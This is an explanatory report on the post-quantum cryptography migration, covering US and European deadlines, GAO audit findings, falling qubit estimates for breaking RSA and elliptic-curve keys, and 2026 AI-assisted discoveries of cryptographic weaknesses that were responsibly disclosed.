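In July 2024 the White House estimated for Congress that migrating priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year, in 2024 dollars and excluding national security systems. If the total stayed the same but agencies had to spend it between mid-2026 and the end of 2031, the annual cost would be about $1.3 billion. The order provides no money and applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". M-26-15 calls for each agency's migration plan to include an estimate of the money and staff needed, so a better estimate of the total may follow.

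The most thorough measure of progress is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined whether 24 large agencies kept a proper inventory, had identified the funding they would need and had tested the new algorithms. No agency had done all three. According to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026), only one had fully completed any of them.

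Most inventories left out some high-impact systems or high-value assets, and agencies blamed a lack of expertise, procedures and automated tools. One department told the auditors that its unclassified systems support more than 4 million devices. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity, replied that it had always meant the inventory to become more detailed each year. That is partly fair, but agencies had been reporting since 2023. M-26-15 assumes that agencies have "already identified" the old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, which seems optimistic when so many had not listed all their important systems.

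The audit covers February 2024 to September 2025, so it predates the new deadlines and cannot show whether they are working. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agreed, two agreed in part, seven took no position, one disagreed with three of its four recommendations, and the Interior Department didn't respond. In an earlier audit, from November 2024, GAO found that the national strategy had incomplete milestones and no performance measures, partly because no single organisation was responsible for coordinating it. These problems may explain some of the drift.

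More recent evidence is patchier. FedTech (2026) reported in May that experts on an industry panel said many agencies could not confidently identify the cryptography protecting their systems. Rosa Underwood, a cybersecurity adviser at the government's purchasing agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that some agencies were partly prepared and others were not prepared at all.

Products are also advancing unevenly. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, found in 2026 that suppliers were shipping post-quantum key exchange while signatures lagged, according to a summary by Ivezic (2026), *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*. The security company Forescout looked at OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, on devices in its customers' networks. In its April 2026 data, half of ordinary IT devices had a version that supports post-quantum cryptography, compared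 with 16% of industrial devices and 6% of medical ones. All three shares were rising, but at the current pace Forescout doesn't expect industrial and medical devices to finish the move this decade. Its figures are not specific to the government, and devices with a supported version may not be using post-quantum cryptography.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar schedule in March 2025. It asks organisations to find their vulnerable cryptography and draw up a plan by 2028, migrate their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The 2028 milestone calls for only an inventory and a plan, although *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists Britain among countries with milestones between 2028 and 2030 for making critical government systems quantum-safe. The EU's roadmap of June 2025 asks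 member states to start by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and move as many medium-risk ones as feasible by the end of 2035. The British and EU documents are guidance, whereas American agencies are under a presidential order.

The resemblance is partly deliberate, since governments want their systems to keep working together. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts 24 jurisdictions with some kind of date and observes that regulators keep setting earlier ones. Governments agree less on algorithms. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, reports that the Netherlands recommends two key-exchange methods besides ML-KEM and that Malaysia is developing its own algorithms. Goldberg and Voci cite IPsec, a protocol for private networks, as a warning. Without a common standard,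 its suppliers shipped incompatible post-quantum methods, which delayed the migration by years.

### Did anyone calculate the dates?

Neither the order nor M-26-15 contains Mosca's sum. The order gives harvesting as a reason to act, but it has no figure for how long secrets must last, how long migration takes or when the attack will come. The government's estimates suggest the calculation would have been awkward. According to M-26-15, a code-breaking quantum computer may arrive in the coming decade, while NIST expects adoption of the new algorithms to take 10 to 20 years. On those figures, migration could take longer than the time left before the attack, even without counting the years that secrets must last, and no deadline that agencies could realistically meet would pass Mosca's test for every system.

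We can still use the inequality to see what the earlier date achieves. GAO cites experts who think a code-breaking machine may be 10 to 20 years away. If it arrives at the end of 2036, a system that changes its key exchange at the end of 2030 will have protected all its secrets that last up to six years, while one that waits until the end of 2035 will have protected only those that last a year or less. If the machine arrives at the end of 2046, the limits are 16 years and 11. In all four cases, anyone who has recorded health records that must stay private for 25 years or more will be able to read them. The earlier deadline mostly helps protect secrets that last roughly 5 to 15 years, which probably covers a good deal of government business.

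The one-year gap between the 2030 and 2031 deadlines also looks like a practical choice. Signatures have no shelf life, so a gap calculated from the inequality would equal the shelf life of the secrets, and one year would suit secrets that last one year. Goldberg and Voci think the sequence reflects what is already available. They also infer from the 2031 date that the government sees a "non-negligible chance" of a code-breaking machine around then. They may well be right, but the government is also willing to leave old signatures on its lower-priority systems until 2035.

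Other dates in the programme have similar origins. The White House chose 2035 more than two years before NIST finished the standards, so nobody could have reliably estimated how long migration would take. Regenscheid (2026) already presented 2030 and 2035 as NIST's proposed dates in March, three months before the order. The order seems to have taken a year that suppliers were already working towards and made it binding for the most important systems. Estimates of the threat also mattered, because the research that led Google and Cloudflare to aim for 2029 made 2035 harder to defend.

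Mosca's reasoning has influenced the order of the work more than the deadlines. Key exchange comes before signatures, and M-26-15 gives priority to data that will still be sensitive in 2030, a simple test of shelf life. The main ranking, however, is based on potential harm, so a system can count as high impact because an outage would be dangerous, even if its data is worthless within an hour. An archive with a moderate rating may wait until 2035 even though its contents must stay private for decades, unless the agency moves it up the list. An AI developer could learn more from this programme about how to rank systems and put pressure on suppliers than about how to calculate a deadline.

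### Do fixed dates help?

The years from 2022 to 2025 are the best argument for fixed dates. Agencies had a distant goal, a yearly reporting duty and no deadline for replacing anything, and GAO found that most had not even completed their lists. The security firm GuidePoint, in *Migrate by Risk, Not by Checkbox*, writes that the earlier policies lacked "teeth on the timeline". Dates also help suppliers, who are reluctant to redesign a product until they know customers will demand it. Once the redesigned product exists, hospitals and small businesses can buy it too. Coker quotes NIST's view that the deadlines "leave little margin" and require immediate work by agencies and suppliers.

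Goldberg and Voci cite IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, as a technology the government spread through its own purchasing. The precedent is ambiguous because OMB first told agencies to prepare their main networks for IPv6 by 2008 and was still issuing new IPv6 deadlines in 2020.

Agencies may meet the dates only on paper. The order requires them to "transition" their systems but does not define the word. A system that supports ML-KEM and still accepts the old key exchange could count as transitioned, although it may remain open to attack. M-26-15 suggests ensuring that devices can be configured to accept only approved algorithms, but sets no deadline for doing so. The old methods are only deprecated after 2030, so an agency could report success that year and leave them switched on until 2035.

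Agencies also largely control what they must report. They rate the impact of their own systems and decide which other systems are especially vulnerable. Their migration plans were due on October 22, 2026, and had to align with IR 8547, whose final version NIST published five days later. Each plan needed a ranking of systems, milestones, a budget and a strategy for managing risk. An agency with a poor inventory can still produce all of these, and its plan will look complete because nobody knows what is missing.

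These problems are a reason to define completion as turning the old method off, but not to drop the dates, since the earlier programme had plenty of paperwork without them. For key exchange on a public website, anyone can check this by connecting to the server and offering only the old method. If the server accepts, the migration is unfinished. Signatures are harder to check, because an agency would have to know that none of its devices still accepts a signature made with the old method.

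## Google and Cloudflare move their target to 2029

On March 25, 2026, Google set a 2029 deadline for replacing its quantum-vulnerable cryptography, and on April 7 Cloudflare chose the same year. Most of the news was about how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a real key, and no one had unveiled a machine close to doing so. Planners can use such size estimates to revise Z, the time until the attack arrives.

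### How many qubits the attack needs

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is fragile. On good current hardware, about one operation in a thousand fails, and breaking a real key takes many millions of operations in a row. Designers therefore spread each piece of information over a group of physical qubits and constantly check the group for errors, so that it behaves like a single reliable qubit, called a logical qubit. The size of the machine depends on how many logical qubits the attack needs and how many physical qubits each one requires. Researchers can reduce both numbers through theoretical work before anyone builds the machine.

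Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. They called these ballpark figures and assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits that interact only with their neighbours, one error per thousand operations, a round of error checking every microsecond, and control electronics that react within ten microseconds. A 2012 estimate with much the same assumptions was a billion qubits.

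Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept those assumptions and reduced the machine to under a million qubits. Approximate arithmetic, which works with much smaller intermediate numbers, cut the logical qubits needed from about 6,200 to about 1,400. Packing idle logical qubits more tightly reduced the physical qubits needed for each one from 1,352 to 430. But the run time rose from eight hours to about five days. The 2019 design uses 5.9 million qubit-days and the 2025 design about 4.5 million, so the new design mostly uses a smaller machine for longer. An attacker who wants to read an archive of old messages would accept the longer run time.

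The next estimate was for elliptic-curve keys rather than RSA keys. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper from Google and three partner institutions, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and 18 to 23 minutes, on hardware like the kind Gidney assumed. The previous estimate was about 9 million qubits. Half of the work is the same for every key, so a machine that did it in advance could break a given key in 9 to 12 minutes. Elliptic-curve keys became popular because they are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, but their shorter length also means that a smaller quantum computer can break them.

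Google's researchers published a zero-knowledge proof instead of their method, which they thought might help an attacker. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This one shows that the researchers have a circuit of a given size for the most computationally demanding step of the attack, and that it gave correct answers on 9,000 random inputs. Readers can therefore trust the stated size without being able to copy the circuit. The proof does not show whether anyone can build the hardware to run it.

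Within days, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) published *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, which changed the type of quantum computer as well. Most of them work at Oratomic, a company that develops quantum computers from single atoms held in place by laser beams. The lasers can move the atoms, so any qubit can interact with any other, which allows error correction with far fewer qubits. Cloudflare estimates that this approach needs three or four physical qubits per logical one, compared with around a thousand for a typical superconducting design.

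The drawback is speed, since Cain and colleagues assume that each round of error checking takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than in the Google estimates. Their design with 11,961 qubits would need about 264 days to break one elliptic-curve key. The smallest version, with 9,739 qubits, would need about two and a half years, going by the operation times in the paper. A machine with 26,000 qubits might break an elliptic-curve key in ten days, and one with 102,000 might break an RSA key in 97 days. The two faster designs depend on running many operations in parallel, and Cain and colleagues call their qubit counts preliminary.

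Cloudflare described the two results as independent advances, which is only partly true. The Oratomic team developed its own error correction but ran Google's circuits on it, so a mistake in the circuits would affect both estimates.

The estimates have continued to fall. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe et al., 2026), written by a team nearly all from the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits built to suppress bit flips, one of the two main types of error. The estimate assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. If each qubit has one about every hour, the machine needs some 45,000 qubits. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to get near 100,000 qubits without changing his physical assumptions, and later teams reached their lower estimates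 by changing those assumptions.

### From a number of qubits to a date

The attack becomes possible once a quantum computer is large enough to run it. Hardware builders are making larger machines while theorists are reducing the size required, so Z can shrink even if hardware doesn't improve.

In March 2026, according to Cain and colleagues, the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Experimenters had run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms. They had also trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, but had not computed with that array. For illustration, the table below assumes that researchers could compute with 500 qubits in 2026 and that this number doubles every year.

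| Estimate | Type of key | Physical qubits | Time per key | Year a machine is large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 2041 |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | 2037 |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 2036 |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 2034 |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days | 2032 |
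| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 2031 |

The dates in the table differ by ten years, even though every row assumes the same growth in hardware. If the number of qubits doubled only every two years, the dates would run from 2035 to 2057. Theoretical progress matters more when hardware improves slowly. A twentyfold cut in the number of qubits required saves about four years at the table's growth rate and nearly nine at the slower rate.

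The calculation is crude because it treats atoms and superconducting circuits as one technology and ignores how well the qubits work. Still, it shows which row a cautious planner should use. An attacker needs only one working type of machine and one vulnerable type of key, so Z is the earliest plausible date. Several groups are pursuing each of at least four kinds of hardware. If each kind had an independent 10% chance of success by some year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 34%. The chances are surely correlated, but the combined chance would still be higher than the chance for any one kind.

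### What the two companies promised

Google announced the 2029 target in a short post, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*. SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) dates it to March 25, and SecureWorld's *Google Sets 2029 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) attributes it to Heather Adkins, who runs security engineering, and the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg. The post cites progress in hardware, error correction and factoring estimates as the reasons for the new date, but doesn't forecast when the attack will come. It gives no dated steps, only the example of post-quantum signatures in Android 17, although SecureWorld described the deadline as backed by concrete engineering milestones.

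The announcement came several days before either of the March papers. Google presumably knew its own result already, but outsiders had to take the new date on trust until the papers appeared.

*Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security* (Cloudflare, 2026) gave a more specific schedule. Most of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare's network already used post-quantum encryption, so the remaining work was mostly authentication. The first milestone, set for the middle of 2026, was support for ML-DSA signatures on connections between Cloudflare and its customers' own servers. Support on connections between visitors and Cloudflare is due by the middle of 2027, in its products for private corporate networks by early 2028, and in everything else by 2029. Cloudflare said these dates could change.

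The 2027 step requires a new kind of certificate. A secure web connection normally involves several signatures, and ML-DSA's are large enough that together they slow the connection down. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority signs a single summary of a large batch of certificates, and each site sends a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. Cloudflare can't complete this step alone because browsers also have to support the scheme.

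The matching dates are weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be, because Cloudflare based its date on the two papers and on Google's behaviour. It inferred from Google's new priorities that Google was worried about an attack as early as 2030. It also cited the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, who could not rule out attacks on a few high-value targets in 2029. Each of these companies sells quantum computers or protection against them. But Google and Cloudflare both committed to years of expensive work on their own systems, which they would have had little reason to do for publicity.

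### Why authentication moved ahead of secrecy

Until 2026, most of the migration effort went into key exchange, because attackers can record encrypted traffic and decrypt it later. Google and Cloudflare now both put authentication first. Mosca's inequality explains this change, even though an earlier quantum attack would also expose more recorded traffic.

Suppose a company needs five years from 2026 to replace its signatures. It would finish four years before an attack in 2035, but if the attack came in 2030, attackers could impersonate its servers for a year. The company can still meet the earlier date by working faster.

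If the same company has secrets that must last ten years, an attack in 2035 would put at risk everything it has sent with the old encryption since 2025, and an attack in 2030 would extend the risk back to 2020. The additional messages are all at least a year old, and migrating faster can't protect any that someone has already recorded. A company that still uses the old key exchange should replace it at once, but that was true before the estimates changed.

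Cloudflare also argues that forged signatures do more damage than leaked data, writing that "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic". An attacker who forges a software-signing key can run any program on every machine that installs the attacker's update, and one overlooked remote-login key may be enough to get into a network.

The work also takes longer, because an operator has to add the new signatures, stop accepting the old ones, and then replace every password and access token that passed through the vulnerable system. Websites cannot simply turn off the old signatures, because some visitors use old browsers. Cloudflare suggests that sites instruct newer browsers to require post-quantum protection, so that an attacker cannot make them use the old method.

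Which keys to replace first depends on which type of quantum computer arrives first. A machine that takes 264 days per key can break one or two a year, so its owner would choose long-lived keys that unlock a great deal, such as those of certification authorities. A machine that takes minutes can break tens of thousands a year. Its owner might forge nothing, because forgeries can be noticed, and instead read old recordings undetected. Schmieg compares this possibility to the breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The case for putting authentication first is therefore weaker if the first attackers mainly want to eavesdrop than if they want to break into systems.

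### What the experts expect

The best-known attempt to put a probability on Z is an annual survey that Mosca helps run for the Global Risk Institute. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 specialists how likely someone was to build a quantum computer able to break 2,048-bit RSA within 24 hours. The average estimates were 28% to 49% for the next ten years and 51% to 70% for the next fifteen.

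The specialists chose from broad bands, such as 30% to 70%, and the two figures in each range come from reading every answer pessimistically or optimistically about the pace of progress, so the ranges are not margins of error. The specialists also disagreed more widely than the averages show. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that on the ten-year question, six of the 26 put the chance above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less.

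A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) had reported a ten-year estimate of 19% to 34%. Opinion may have shifted that much, but the number of respondents also fell from 32 to 26, and two or three people can noticeably move the average in so small a group. None of the 26 was based in China. The question also leaves out elliptic-curve keys, which are probably easier to break.

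The survey closed before the spring papers appeared, so its numbers were partly out of date when Mosca and Piani published them in March 2026. Ivezic would rather track measurable properties of quantum computers, such as how many logical qubits they have, how many operations they can complete before failing, and how fast they run. Those measurements would show progress sooner than an annual poll, but they can't fully replace expert opinion, because someone still has to judge how quickly the machines will improve.

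Public measurements would also miss secret projects. Most of the 22 specialists who commented on covert research thought it could shift the date by two years or more. The physicist Scott Aaronson warned at the end of 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of the attack, and Google's decision to withhold its circuits suggests this has begun. Planners may have less public evidence as the date gets closer.

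A 2029 deadline can make sense even if an attack by then is unlikely. In the 2024 survey, the optimistic reading already gave about a 14% chance of one by the end of 2029. A company that considered this too great a risk could have chosen the same deadline then, without the 2026 papers. Gidney reasoned similarly when he supported NIST's draft dates of 2030 and 2035. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

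### The case for doubting the estimates

Sceptics can point out that more than thirty years after Shor published his algorithm, quantum computers have factored almost nothing with it. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus published *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*, in which they matched the published records using that equipment. The paper is a joke, but its argument is serious. The larger records used numbers with specially related factors, or relied on ordinary computers to do the hard part beforehand, so they were no evidence of progress towards breaking real keys.

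Babbush and colleagues agree that factoring records are a poor measure, but draw the opposite conclusion. Without error correction, a machine that makes one mistake per thousand operations can't get far into a calculation that includes 70 million of the most resource-intensive operations. Once errors fall below a certain threshold, however, adding more physical qubits makes each logical qubit much more reliable. In Gidney's design, using 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit reduces errors to about one in a million billion rounds of checking. A machine could therefore go quickly from factoring trivial numbers to breaking real keys. Google's circuits need about eight times as many logical qubits for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key as for a 32-bit one, and engineers who had solved the problems of scaling might soon build the larger machine. By this reasoning, a public demonstration on a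 32-bit key would come too late to serve as a warning.

Google had passed the threshold on a small scale by early 2025. Ivezic reports that a logical qubit on Google's Willow chip survived more than twice as long as the chip's best physical qubit. This is a better sign of progress than any factoring record, although storing one logical qubit is still far from computing with 1,200.

A harder objection to answer is that the estimates describe machines that have not been built, and that designs with fewer qubits usually need more demanding hardware. Babbush and colleagues discuss a competing design called Pinnacle, which would break RSA with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits but needs each qubit to connect to ten others. They think a simpler machine with half a million qubits is probably easier to build. Even the estimates for simpler designs may be too optimistic. Ivezic (2026), in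 *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, notes that Gidney's figure assumes a grid with no defective qubits, which no manufacturer can guarantee.

Nobody has shown all the parts of the atomic machine working together at the required scale. Cain and colleagues assume error checking several times faster than a recent experiment achieved, and they extrapolated the lowest error rates because those were too small to simulate. The machine would also have to run for months on a single key while replacing atoms that escape from the lasers.

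The reply about thresholds explains the factoring records well but doesn't do much to resolve these engineering doubts. It also makes the forecast harder to test. If an attack in 2030 is compatible with a lack of visible progress, then years of disappointing results are only weak evidence against one, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the forecast. The measurements Ivezic proposes partly solve this problem, because years without growth in the number of working logical qubits would be real evidence for the sceptics.

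The sceptics may well be right about 2030. But to justify waiting, they would have to be confident that every approach will be slow, because a migration that starts after they are proved wrong will finish years too late.

### A faster clock and the same amount of work

Cloudflare wrote that the new results had moved the expected date of the attack well ahead of typical forecasts of 2035 or later. If its reading of Google is right, the earliest date to plan for moved about five years earlier, and the public evidence for the change appeared within two weeks.

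The new target did not shorten the work. Cloudflare began preparing for the migration in 2019, switched on post-quantum encryption for all its customers' websites in 2022, and was protecting about two-thirds of its human traffic by 2026. Full protection in 2029 would make it a ten-year project, at a company with unusual expertise and control over one end of every connection. The work now has a higher priority, but old browsers still can't check the new signatures, and Cloudflare's suppliers still have to wait for their own suppliers. The target also covers only Cloudflare's own products, so many of its customers will still have to migrate their own servers.

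In April 2026, an organisation that had waited for firmer evidence about Z would still have had both halves of the migration to do, with less than four years left if the attack came in 2030. Cloudflare had finished most of the first half while the attack still seemed far away, so it could respond to the news by concentrating on signatures.

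## AI finds weaknesses in deployed cryptography, 2026

Google and Cloudflare chose 2029 because of news about quantum computers, and almost every published estimate of Z is also about quantum computers. In the second half of 2026, however, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography by working on the mathematics. Two of the three findings concern methods that people already use, and early press reports conflated those two.

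| Made public | What the AI models found | Already in use? | How serious it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | An attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | No | Its designers withdrew it |
| November 30 | A quantum algorithm for the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes | Far from practical |
| December 2 | Undisclosed weaknesses in other cryptography | Yes | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US officials |

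Anyone who confused the November and December findings might have slowed a migration just when officials wanted it to speed up. A flaw in ML-KEM would be a reason to hesitate before installing it, while a flaw in the methods it replaces is a reason to install it sooner.

### HAWK falls in 60 hours

HAWK, a candidate in NIST's continuing search for more signature standards, had survived two years of expert review but had not been deployed. On July 28, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com.

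Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. A scheme with 128-bit strength should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. Halving its strength to 64 bits divides the work by about 18 billion billion, leaving 2⁶⁴ steps, which is within reach of a large computing cluster if the steps are simple.

The withdrawal didn't harm users, since public competitions are meant to find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme. But it did make two years of expert review look like weaker evidence that a scheme is secure. It is hard to say how much weaker, because one success doesn't show how many other schemes AI models have attacked and failed to break.

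### The lattice papers

On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical grids behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had shown them two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also on November 30.

The results depend on a shortcut in the design of the standards. A lattice with no pattern takes a large table of numbers to describe, so its keys are large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices built from blocks with a regular algebraic structure, so a short list of numbers describes each block. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might exploit this regularity. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, explains that the most practical attacks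 essentially ignored it until now. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the regularity.

When the number of steps in an attack is exponential in the block size n, doubling n roughly squares that number. The new algorithm takes roughly n^(c × log n) steps, where c depends on the number of blocks. With base-2 logarithms, this equals 2^(c × (log n)²). Since log 256 is 8 and log 512 is 9, doubling the block size from 256 to 512 raises the exponent only from 64c to 81c. Enlarging the blocks therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

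CIRG's members, who used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG calls this scale "galactic". On the rough formula above, c would have to be well over 15. If c were 1, attacking a block of 256 would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarming. Google's circuits for breaking an elliptic-curve key, by comparison, need about 70 million (roughly 2²⁶) of their most demanding operations.

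The standards also avoid the case in which the algorithm gains most. They fix the block size at 256 and increase security by adding blocks. ML-KEM uses two, three or four blocks, depending on the security level. More blocks mean a larger c, which helps explain CIRG's advice to choose the highest security level each application can support.

The result still matters. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future and doesn't know whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" about how well the mathematics of both standards will hold up in the long term. However, Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthen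 the theory behind unstructured lattices.

Ryan told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is more dangerous than the new algorithm. CIRG recommended continuing the migration, since delay would leave data protected by methods that a far smaller quantum computer could break.

### Weaknesses that nobody will name

On December 2, the NSA advised everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the NSA said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies did not name any algorithms. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over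 Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. The next day, British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and that it posed "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

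Anthropic (2026) published the fullest account on December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

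A flaw in the mathematics is harder to fix than a bug. A programmer can correct a bug in one product and issue a new version within days, but when the method itself is weak, every correct implementation of it is weak too, and owners have to replace it everywhere. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third with a similar model might well do the same.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have disclosed whether the discoveries weaken the affected methods or break them completely.

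Some early coverage claimed more than the record supports. On December 2, Otto presented the NSA's advisory as following from the lattice papers, but the two companies ruled out that link three days later. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributes to the NSA a claim it did not make. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, wrote that the NSA had warned that adversaries are storing data to unlock "once AI breakthroughs mature". The NSA wrote only of waiting until "the capabilities become available", which could equally refer to quantum computers.

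### What outsiders inferred

The NSA's technical guidance is more specific than the statements. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, inferred from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves, chiefly P-256 and Curve25519, protect most web connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum key exchange.

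The argument rests on the NSA's instruction to operators to check for algorithms that are on neither its current approved list, CNSA 2.0, nor the previous one. The NSA's examples include a signature method that normally uses a 256-bit curve, pairing-based cryptography (most of which works with numbers of about that size), and elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. RSA is not among them. Where an organisation can't yet install ML-DSA, the NSA accepts P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. It also accepted a widely available hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM, although it had previously recommended against hybrids, and Valsorda takes this as a sign of hurry.

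Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the NSA's earlier list already left out P-256 and included 3,072-bit RSA. An official who knew of no discovery might have chosen the same examples. A footnote about RSA is harder to explain without a discovery. It allows 2,048-bit keys where old equipment needs them, even though these keys are also off the list and cryptographers normally rate them as somewhat weaker than P-256. Valsorda quotes no similar exception for P-256. The NSA may have made the RSA exception only because it knows how much old equipment is limited to 2,048-bit RSA.

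Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Bruce Schneier updated a blog post on December 3 to say that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They call a method broken if any attack takes less work than the method was supposed to require. Breaking P-256 on an ordinary computer should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, so an attack that took 2¹¹⁰ would count as a break even though nobody could carry it out.

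Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had been briefed and went further, telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that Prince then backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The public case against P-256 therefore consists of a careful reading of one document and a second-hand report from an unnamed source. Neither the government nor the companies had confirmed it by December 7.

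Who is right makes little difference to the long-term plan, because RSA and every elliptic curve were due for replacement anyway. It matters more to an organisation that needs a stopgap, because moving from P-256 to RSA helps if Valsorda is right but would be wasted work if RSA turned out to be weak too.

### Urgency without an emergency

Officials were asking for speed while denying that there was an emergency, which confused many people. The two positions are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian summarized Joyce's view as treating the matter as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

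The agencies responded differently. NIST (2026) affirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. Soghoian reports that it also promised a faster schedule for withdrawing the old algorithms. The existing schedule, by Moody and colleagues, had been final for only five weeks. Britain's NCSC called for urgent action but kept its timelines, which run to 2035. Otto quotes its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommending "a measured approach" for most users.

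Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own date forward the most. They had expected to finish migrating their systems in "several years", and now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. That left them less than seven months. Cloudflare's migration is a ten-year project, but Cloudflare started before the standards existed and has to change a network that much of the web runs on, while the two AI companies can buy many of the parts ready-made. They haven't said which of their systems the target covers.

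Their new date is still among the best public evidence of how serious the weaknesses are, because these companies know the details and would probably not disrupt their own engineering for a purely academic problem. But it doesn't show that an attack is close, since both companies have particular reasons to be cautious. They are obvious targets for foreign intelligence services, and either would look foolish if attackers exploited a weakness it had found itself.

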